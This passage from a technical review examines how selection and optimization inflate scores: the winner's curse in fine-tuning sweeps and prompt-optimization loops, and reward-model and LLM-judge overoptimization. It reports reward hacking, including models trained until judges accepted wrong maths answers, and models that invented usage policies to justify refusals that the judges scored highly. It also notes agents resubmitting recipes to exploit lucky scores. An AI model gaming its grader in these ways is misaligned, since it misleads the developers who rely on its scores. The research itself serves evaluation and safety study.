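The last two rows of the table add a blind-spot error that varies across recipes with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of true quality. At 2,000 prompts, this error raises the inflation from a little over 1 point to about 4.5, of which chance accounts for only 0.9. With unlimited prompts, the inflation would still be nearly 4 points.

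Blind spots also make the obvious correction fail. A developer doesn't know s but can estimate it by subtracting the chance variance from the variance of the scores and taking the square root. This works in the first row, where 3.8² is about 14.5, the chance variance is 10.5, and the remaining 4 is the square of the true 2-point spread. In the third row, the same subtraction leaves 8, because it counts differences in blind-spot error as differences in quality. The developer would put the winner's true quality at 77.0%, when it is really 73.5%. The developer can't detect this mistake from one grader's scores and would need human labels or a second grader.

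### Shared prompts and related recipes

The 3.2-point error is right if the developer scores each recipe on its own random prompts, or if the recipes' successes and failures on shared prompts are unrelated. In practice, developers score every recipe on the same prompts, and fine-tuned versions of one base model tend to fail on the same ones. If the selection set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together. This shared error cancels when the developer compares recipes, so e should exclude it.

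The remaining noise comes from the prompts on which recipes disagree. If two recipes with similar scores disagree on a fraction d of n prompts, the recipe-specific variance is about d/(2n). Two unrelated models that each pass 70% of prompts would disagree on 42% of them, which gives the earlier value of e, 3.2 points. If the models disagree on only 25%, e falls to 2.5 points. The winner then scores about 78.5%, but its true pass rate is about 73.3%, so the inflation is 5.2 points instead of 7.3. Any sweep that saves prompt-by-prompt results has the data for this calculation.

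Scoring all 150 recipes on the same prompts still leaves an error in the winner's absolute score, because an easy set of prompts makes every recipe look too good. Scoring the starting model on those prompts too removes much of this error from the reported gain, but not all of it, since different prompts may be easy for the starting model.

The normality assumption is reasonable for chance error on a few hundred prompts but more doubtful for true quality. A few recipes that wreck the model, and so could never win, will stretch the lower tail and raise the estimate of s. The formula then overstates how much of the winner's lead is real. It is safer to estimate s from recipes that could plausibly have won.

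Recipes are not independent when agents copy one another's code. Suppose the last 30 recipes in a search are near-copies with the same true quality, so that s is zero within the group. On 200 prompts, the highest-scoring one will still beat the group's average by about 6.6 points through luck alone. An agent that resubmits an unchanged recipe is deliberately exploiting the same kind of luck.

### Training seeds

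So far, e has covered only the choice of prompts. The random seed also matters, since two training runs of the same recipe produce different models. Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce this variation, because it only gives a more precise score for a model that may have come out unusually well or badly.

Suppose training seeds add a standard deviation of 1.5 points to the sweep with 2,000 prompts and no blind spots. The winner then measures about 77.2%. If the developer deploys the winning weights, the model keeps the benefit of a lucky seed, and its true safety rate is about 76.1%. If the developer retrains the recipe or applies it to a larger model, that benefit is lost and the expected rate is 73.9%. A developer can measure the seed effect by training one recipe several times, scoring every copy on the same prompts, and subtracting the variance due to prompt noise from the variance of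 the scores.

Chen and colleagues used three seeds to train each recipe proposed by a human researcher. But their agents submitted one model per attempt, and the winning deception recipe specifies a single seed, 42. Because the study is about recipes and also applies them to larger models, the relevant figure is a recipe's expected quality when it is retrained.

Results also vary between whole searches. In an experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working environment and compared the best of the first 150 recipes under each condition. With the full environment, the best recipe closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score. It closed 17.1% without a shared forum for results, and 29.4% without internet access but with a stored literature review. Each figure came from a single search, and when the researchers repeated a condition, the results differed by more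 than the gaps between conditions. The inflation formula gives an average over many searches, so any one winner's score may be inflated by considerably more or less.

### Choosing what to estimate

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of online A/B tests, distinguishes two definitions of the winner's curse. The first is the gap between the winning estimate and the selected option's true value. The second is the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option available. In the 200-prompt example, the best of the 150 recipes has a true score of about 75.3%. The winning score is 7.3 points above the winner's true score but only 4.8 above the best recipe's. The 2.5-point difference is the quality lost by choosing the wrong recipe. A developer can correct the reported score afterwards, but that doesn't recover the lost quality.

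Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose evaluating the whole search procedure. They want to estimate the average performance on fresh data if someone repeated the search with the same budget and deployed whatever it returned each time. The 72.8% in the example is such an average over many possible sweeps, so the winner of a particular sweep could be better or worse.

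SIREN, a method from Zhang and colleagues, takes a fixed shortlist of candidates after the search has ended, along with a pool of test items that the search never used, and repeatedly splits the pool in two. It weights the candidates using one part and measures the weighted result on the other, so luck in the choice doesn't carry over to the measurement. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, reporting the winner's own score could overstate performance enough to change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default.

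The choice of weights limits what a developer can learn from SIREN about the top recipe. With the setting used in the main experiments, two candidates that score 0.80 and 0.70 get weights of about 0.52 and 0.48. The result is close to an average over the shortlist, whereas most developers deploy only the top scorer. A setting that gives the top scorer more weight would be closer to what they do, but the proofs cover simply picking the top scorer only under an extra condition.

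### Measuring inflation in loops that rewrite instructions

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured inflation directly. They had Qwen models improve their own instructions over 20 rounds, and scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out items. In each round, a model saw its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a small selection set, which was the same in every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction.

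The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). In the main study, which Hu and Tang planned in writing before the first run, the example mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set changed only the accuracy of the scores. The table gives averages over eight runs for the rule that accepts any measured improvement, which Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance.

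| Model size and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth, Banking77. Using more items led to better instructions on TREC but made no detectable improvement on GSM8K. On Banking77 with 16 items, the loops' own scores rose steadily by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

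One reason is that most proposals were bad. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out set, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. When most candidates are bad, accepting only apparent improvements adds its own bias. If a single candidate is truly worse by one standard deviation of the noise, its measured gain is still right on average. But the loop keeps the candidate only when noise makes it look better, and in those cases the measured gain is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations.

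The predictions from the derivation above matched these data fairly well. Hu and Tang repeatedly split the held-out items, using one part to choose the best candidate of each round and the other to measure what share of its lead over its competitors was real. With the normal model, the predicted share was off by an average of 0.064 across nine settings, on a scale where 1 means the whole lead was real. The error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the observed distribution of effects, which had heavy tails. With 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the best candidate's measured lead was real.

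A second check used changes accepted in the first round of ordinary loops, before any reuse of the selection set. For this check, the formula also needed an estimate of how good proposals usually are, which came from a separate pilot run. With 16 items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. Errors were larger in individual settings, each of which had only a handful of accepted changes. On Banking77, for example, the observed overstatement was 12.9 points, and the prediction was 7.0. The formula can show whether inflation is likely to be 1 point or 10, but it isn't precise enough to correct one winner's score and report the result as a measurement.

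Reported gains were still inflated with a newer model and a competent starting instruction. With Qwen3.5-4B and 16 items, the loops' reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out scores changed by −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these eight runs after seeing the first half, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. The result matters for developers because when a sweep starts from a good recipe, the candidates differ little in true quality, so luck decides more of the ranking.

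### Acceptance rules and lock-in

A natural response to noisy scores is to require stronger evidence before accepting a change. Hu and Tang tested three such rules in the main study. The first used a McNemar test, which requires a statistically significant advantage on the items where exactly one of two instructions succeeds. The second, select-then-confirm, chose the best candidate on half the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third, a Bayesian gate, used a pilot run to estimate how often proposals help and accepted a candidate only if its expected true gain was positive.

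None of these methods beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian gate ended 2.1 points lower on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, a difference that chance could explain. McNemar tests lowered scores on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one, because they rejected most of the real improvements along with the false ones.

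The rules had looked better when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions with fresh items. At 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian gate did 0.77 points better, mostly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. About six in ten of the changes it accepted were still harmful, about the same share as under greedy acceptance.

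Hu and Tang suggest that *lock-in* may explain why this advantage disappears in whole runs. Suppose the current instruction is truly 70% accurate but scored 76% on the selection set. A new version that is truly 73% accurate and scores 73% will look 3 points worse and lose. The current instruction's luck therefore acts as a hidden threshold for every later candidate. This makes greedy acceptance more cautious than it appears, so adding a formal threshold achieves less. The loop may also reject real improvements and keep an instruction that won partly by luck.

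The evidence for lock-in is suggestive. With 16 items, changes accepted against an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model would give for fresh items. The same pattern appeared with 64 and 256 items. But the size of the effect depends on how much of the current instruction's luck later versions inherit, and Hu and Tang did not isolate the mechanism in an experiment.

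Drawing new selection items every round would prevent lock-in, but it isn't clearly an improvement. In one exploratory comparison on TREC, with 64 items and three runs per condition, loops with fresh items accepted twice as many changes as loops that reused their items, but gained only 14.4 points compared with 21.3. When most proposals are harmful, each fresh set gives them another chance to look good. The loops with fresh items also had fewer valid candidates per round, so lock-in may not account for the whole difference.

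A sweep that only ranks finished recipes has no current instruction for a lucky score to protect. But something similar can happen when agents build on the top entry of a leaderboard. They then keep developing an early recipe that scored well by luck, and may do no work on a better one whose score was not inflated.

### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang also examined GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely available tools that search for better prompts. GEPA revises instructions based on failures and returns the candidate with the best validation score. With 16 validation items and 1,000 scoring calls, its reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the reported gain was 6.2 points, but the program was actually 0.9 points worse than the original. With 256 items, reported and real gains differed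 by at most 3 points.

Longer searches did not make GEPA's estimates more accurate. At 2,250 calls, the overstatement with 16 items was 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicted. The formula assumes that candidates are generated independently of the validation scores, but GEPA uses those scores to decide which candidates to develop further. An agent-run sweep also uses the scores this way, so the 7.3 points in the example could be too low for such a sweep.

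The 256-item version of GEPA did not find better programs, despite its much better estimates. At 2,250 calls, the 16-item version had built up 91 candidates and the 256-item version only 9, so measuring each candidate better meant trying fewer of them. The 150-recipe example shows the same trade-off. Scoring 150 recipes on 200 prompts takes 30,000 evaluations, which is enough to score 15 recipes on 2,000 prompts each. The winner of that smaller sweep would score about 73.9% and have a true rate of about 73.1%, slightly better than the 72.8% from the larger sweep, with 0.8 points of inflation instead of 7.3. Fifty recipes on 600 prompts would do slightly better again, at 73.3%. The smaller sweeps also cost less, since each recipe requires a training run.

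MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them, so it more closely resembles a sweep over recipes chosen in advance. Here a larger validation set did improve the choice. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77, the programs selected with 16 items were on average 1.6 points worse than the original, although their validation scores implied a 5-point improvement.

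### A 64-item audit

Hu and Tang also tested a small audit, in which they scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses on its candidates. Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points.

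Shrinking each reported gain with the variance formula needs no extra items and also removed most of the average bias. But its typical error was 10.7 points, and within individual settings it remained wrong by as much as 8.5 points, because it can't detect an error that all the candidates share.

An error of 5.7 points is still large when the average real gain is 6.2. Doubling the audit to 128 items lowered the error to 4.4, and Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. If the same grader scores the audit, inflation from the grader's blind spots also remains. In the third row of the 150-recipe table, fresh prompts would remove about 0.9 points of inflation and leave about 3.5.

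### What carries over to fine-tuning sweeps

Hu and Tang's loops produced prompts, and fixed rules scored the answers against known labels. A safety sweep produces fine-tuned models and often scores them with a language-model judge. Chance inflates the winning score in the same way in both cases, but the amount may differ. Fine-tuning recipes may vary more in true quality than rewordings of an instruction do, in which case more of the winner's lead would be real. Judges that grade inconsistently add noise, and so do training seeds, which play no part in a loop that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

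Even their rule-based scores were not perfectly repeatable. With the same starting instruction, the same maths problems and sampling switched off, up to 9.8% of answers changed between right and wrong from one run to another. This happened because of how the inference software batches requests, which affects long answers most. A safety sweep that generates long responses on a busy server is likely to have some of this noise in addition to any from the judge.

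Chen and colleagues report results as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a recipe closes, and this scale magnifies noise. On one hallucination benchmark, the target model started at 57.7%, which left a gap of 42.3 points, so an error of 3.2 points in the raw score becomes an error of 7.6 points in the share closed. Taking the geometric mean over several benchmarks also makes the overall score especially sensitive to luck on the weakest one. Suppose a recipe closes 70%, 70% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, for an overall score of 29%. If luck raises the 5% to 10%, the score rises to about 37%. With an ordinary average, the same luck would add less than 2 points.

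When comparing the agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues warn that the best-of-150 figure is biased upwards. The human researchers contributed 30 recipes across seven of the failures, or about four per failure. Even if the agents' recipes and the human ones had the same average quality, spread and noise, the best of 150 should beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations of the scores on average. A larger search does find better recipes, but in the 200-prompt example only 28% of that lead would be real. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, both for this reason and because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. However, luck can't explain the agents' whole improvement over the untrained models, because the top recipe for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents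 never saw.

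## How the gap between score and quality grows with optimization

When a grader's errors follow a normal distribution, a larger sweep inflates the winning score but still finds a somewhat better recipe on average. But if searching harder turns up outputs that the grader misjudges badly, the winning recipe can get worse while its score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this in language models, and most later studies use their design.

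### The gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues used the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold reward*, as a stand-in for true quality. They collected 100,000 pairs of responses and labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores along the way. Because the gold model costs little to run, they could follow best-of-n sampling up to n = 60,000.

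One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Given ten responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward from 0.48 to −0.34. Given 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which got a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored this above the correct answer, so even the gold reward is an approximation of quality. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

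### The two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model, and let R be the gain in average gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement runs out. The researchers chose both formulas by trial and error, and the reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

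The best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the distance α/2β as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented numbers. The best-of-n curve then peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats.

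| KL divergence | Responses per prompt (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 nats | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 9 nats | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 nats | about 24 million | 0 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. With these numbers, halving or doubling n from 147 lowers the gain by less than 1%, so a developer who knew the curve wouldn't need to stop at exactly the right point. But the proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who sees only that score can't tell where the peak is.

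With the same two constants, the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at about 400 nats, with a gain of about 5. Constants fitted for one method don't carry over to the other's formula, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is five times better. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the model and to damage it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

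### Proxy size, data and model size

Larger proxies gave better results under both methods. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size and β shrank steadily as proxy size increased, so the benefit of a larger proxy came from a slower decline.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

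The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter model as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between the scores was nearly identical. The larger model started from a higher level and gained less from optimization. This comparison covers only two sizes. In these experiments, a KL penalty helped about as much as stopping early.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies if people label fresh outputs and retrain the proxy during optimization. They split a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and assume that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), which simplifies to d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k, so retraining adds βd ln k. They didn't test this prediction, but it is a reason to label new outputs partway through a long search instead of collecting all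 the labels at the start.

### Why noise alone doesn't make the curve fall

If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a fixed positive share of any lead in score is real, as in the earlier calculation for sweeps. A higher proxy score then always goes with a higher expected gold reward, so such noise can flatten the curve but can't make it turn down. The measured curves do turn down, so either the noise has a different distribution or another form of Goodhart's law is involved.

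Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. They interpret β as reflecting this effect, and the difference between α and the slope of the proxy's score as reflecting regressional Goodhart. This is plausible because a larger proxy should score unfamiliar outputs more accurately, but no experiment separated the two effects.

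If most recipes in a sweep make the model worse, luck alone can leave the winner worse than the starting model, as happened in some of Hu and Tang's loops. But normally distributed luck can't make the average winner of a large sweep worse than the average winner of a small one from the same pool. A developer who sees that pattern should look for a blind spot.

### Preference training without a reward model

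Direct preference methods train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, showed that these methods overoptimize too. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of the gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with existing ones.

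Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and got worse from there. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form that describes best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either formula.

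A model trained with DPO can overoptimize even though there is no reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the training data constrains the model. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, and two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is as low for a model that always answers C as for one that splits evenly between A and B, although nobody has rated C. Real datasets leave almost every possible response unrated. Training length is part of a recipe, so a run's quality can peak and decline before the sweep compares it with other runs.

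### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. If a proxy is trained on M comparisons and the model may move at most K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of min(ln M, K). Once K exceeds about ln M, optimizing further against that proxy brings no additional gain. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

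In the proof, each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The starting model chooses responses without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. Two separate arguments limit how far an optimized model's average can rise above μ.

The limit from K rests on a standard inequality. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f,

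E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + ln E_Q[exp(f)].

Let Q describe the starting model's choices and P the optimized model's, and let f = t(r − μ), where r is the chosen response's reward and t > 0. The reward is normal under Q, so the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a fraction p of responses are relevant to a given prompt, at most about 2pM of them can help. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields μ on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Since both limits apply, the gain can't exceed the smaller one.

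Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit. The proxy is the best that can be built from its data, and with such a proxy a larger K never does harm. The theory therefore explains why gains run out but not why they reverse. A reversal requires a proxy that is worse than the best one its data allow.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold reward. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers tried best-of-N up to N = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain. For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and a line in ln M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to tell the two apart. Lines in √M and M explained 80.3% and 57.1%. For the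 two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit significantly better than ln M.

The abstract reports fits between 97% and 99%, but that range excludes the runs with noisy labels. In those runs, where random noise reversed about a third of the preferences, the fits fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and ln M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The evidence that gains grow very slowly with data is strong, but the exact form of that growth is less certain.

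Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest 1,000. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels. They also fitted only the peak gain against M, so the suggestion to set K near ln M rests on the theory.

### Language-model judges as the proxy

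All of these proxies produced a number directly. Sweeps more often use a judge that gives a written verdict on a response, and several studies from 2026 tested such judges under optimization pressure.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) uses school maths problems because a simple rule can check the final answer, so the gold measure is actual correctness. Wang used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to train models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to satisfy a judge that was given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The table shows results for the smaller model under four judges, before training and after about 150 steps.

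| Judge | Test answers accepted | Test answers correct | Wrong training answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 16% → 47% |

The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start, the less the training fooled it. The rank correlation across 12 pairings of model and judge was −0.69, with a wide interval of −0.94 to −0.14. Even the best judge's rate of accepting wrong answers roughly tripled, so an error rate measured before optimization can greatly understate the rate afterwards. The answers that fooled it looked like ordinary mistakes. In one, every step is right until the last sum, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

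These runs had no early phase of improvement. Average test accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any check in any of the 12 pairings. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused that model's failure to improve. The smaller model showed no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so the judges may not explain why it failed to improve, but they do explain why its accuracy collapsed to 2%.

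Quality therefore doesn't always rise and then fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that pattern for ordinary best-of-N sampling, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives three others: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on which outputs the scoring errors favour, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every output does no harm. Since quality can fall from the start, a developer can't assume that the first few steps of a search are safe.

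Two studies disagree about whether reasoning before giving a verdict makes judges more robust. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller judges on its scores. Training against judges that answered directly produced the familiar pattern of a rising judge score and a falling gold score. Gold scores were high when the training used reasoning judges instead.

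In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite in creative writing, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly, yet the direct judges trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average advantage at the peak was 126 Elo points. Writers trained by reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

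Similarity to the gold judge could explain which judges came out ahead in both studies. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasons, and their reasoning judges did well only after learning from its written reasoning. Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge that answers directly, and they suggest that shared preferences could account for part of the direct judges' advantage. When they asked a different judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, the writers trained by direct judges won 42, which is no better than chance.

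Both studies found that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how a judge behaves under optimization. One of Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges worked better as a trainer at 79.2% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Larger judges helped, as larger proxies had in the earlier work. In a descriptive fit to 16 runs, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with 116 to 136 more Elo points.

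The high gold scores in Liu and colleagues' study were the most worrying result for safety work. The trained models had learned to refuse a request by citing a usage policy they had invented to fit it, then to add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge wrongly gave these responses high scores, and so did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A developer watching for the gold score to fall would have seen nothing wrong. Gold curves can reveal errors that the gold judge doesn't share with the proxy, but somebody has to read the outputs to find the rest.

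### A bound on the winning recipe's error

None of these studies measured gold reward across a sweep of recipes, but the part of Aouad and colleagues' proof that concerns K applies to anything a developer selects, including recipes. The derivation below is based on that part of the proof and has no experimental support.

Suppose a developer draws N recipes independently from a fixed pool and keeps the one with the highest score. Relative to picking a recipe at random from the pool, this choice costs at most K = ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, the earlier figure of about 4.0 for N = 150. Define a recipe's error as its score minus its true quality, measured from the average error in the pool. Assume that the errors are *sub-Gaussian* with spread σ, which means that ln E[exp(t × error)] is at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Their tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation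 σ. Setting f = t × error in the inequality and minimizing over t as before gives

expected error of the winner ≤ σ√(2K).

For 150 recipes, this is about 2.8σ. The last column of the table gives the winner's expected error if all the recipes are equally good and their errors are normally distributed, so that only error determines the ranking.

| Recipes | K | Upper bound | Equal recipes, normal errors |
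|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.13σ | 1.03σ |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.92σ | 1.77σ |
| 150 | 4.02 nats | 2.83σ | 2.65σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.44σ | 3.24σ |

Actual inflation can come close to the bound. The bound also assumes less than the earlier inflation formula, which required errors to be independent of quality, so it still holds if the grader overrates the worst recipes most. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and a chance error of 3.2 points, the bound is 9.2 points of inflation, compared with 7.3 from the formula. Any error common to the whole pool adds to this limit, so if the grader overrates every recipe by 5 points, the winner's inflation can be 5 points higher.

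The weak point is σ, because it has to cover rare, large errors. In another invented example, 49 of every 50 recipes in a pool are sound. Their true quality averages 70 with a standard deviation of 2, and the grader scores them correctly. The remaining recipe in every 50 breaks the model in a way the grader misses, so its true quality is 50 but its score is 90.

| Recipes in the sweep | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
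|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| 3 | 72.8 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 76.2 | 68.9 |
| 150 | 89.3 | 51.2 |

This is an overoptimization curve for a sweep, and it peaks at three recipes. The errors in the pool have a standard deviation of 5.6 points. With that as σ, the bound of 2.8σ would be about 16 points, but the winner of 150 recipes has an expected error of 38. The bound still holds because the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition here is about 14 points, which allows an error of about 40. But a developer who estimated σ from the usual spread of errors would badly underestimate how large the winner's error could be. Checking ten random recipes by hand would find no broken ones 82% of the time, so it makes more sense to check the top scorers.

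### Where the analogy with sampling breaks down

The 4.0 nats cover only the choice among recipes, not how far training has moved each model. A single recipe may train for hundreds of steps on data that a grader labelled or filtered, and that run has its own overoptimization curve. If the same grader then picks the winner, the sweep selects among models that may already have exploited the grader's errors.

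Adaptive proposals also violate the independence assumption. Suppose agents work in 15 rounds of ten recipes, and each round's recipes are variations on the previous round's winner. Each round adds at most 1.4 nats, for a total of at most 21, compared with 4.0 for choosing once among 150. The bound on inflation rises from 2.8σ to 6.5σ, where σ now describes the errors that 15 rounds of random variation would produce. The true inflation may be much smaller, but the bound for a single choice no longer applies.

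A developer also cannot borrow α and β from the sampling experiments, because they differ even between two ways of optimizing the same model against the same proxy. After a finished sweep over a fixed pool of N recipes, the developer can measure the curve directly by getting a second score for every recipe, from human labels or another grader. For each n, the developer takes the recipe with the highest original score in every possible subset of n recipes and averages the second scores of these recipes. If i is a recipe's rank by the original score, counting from the lowest, it ranks highest in a fraction C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gao and colleagues used a similar estimator to get results for every n from one batch of responses. If the average second score falls as n grows, the sweep has gone past its peak, although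 the estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches N because it then depends on only a few top recipes.

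## What a KL penalty limits, within a run and across a sweep

Training runs that use a grader's score as a reward usually include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. The reasoning is that a grader is most accurate on outputs like those it was built to score, so a model that stays close to that behaviour has fewer grader errors to exploit. But the penalty acts within each run and doesn't apply when a sweep then chooses among many runs.

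### The penalized objective and its solution

For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving response y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and s(y) the grader's score. Training tries to maximize

E_p[s(y)] − λ × KL(p ‖ p₀),

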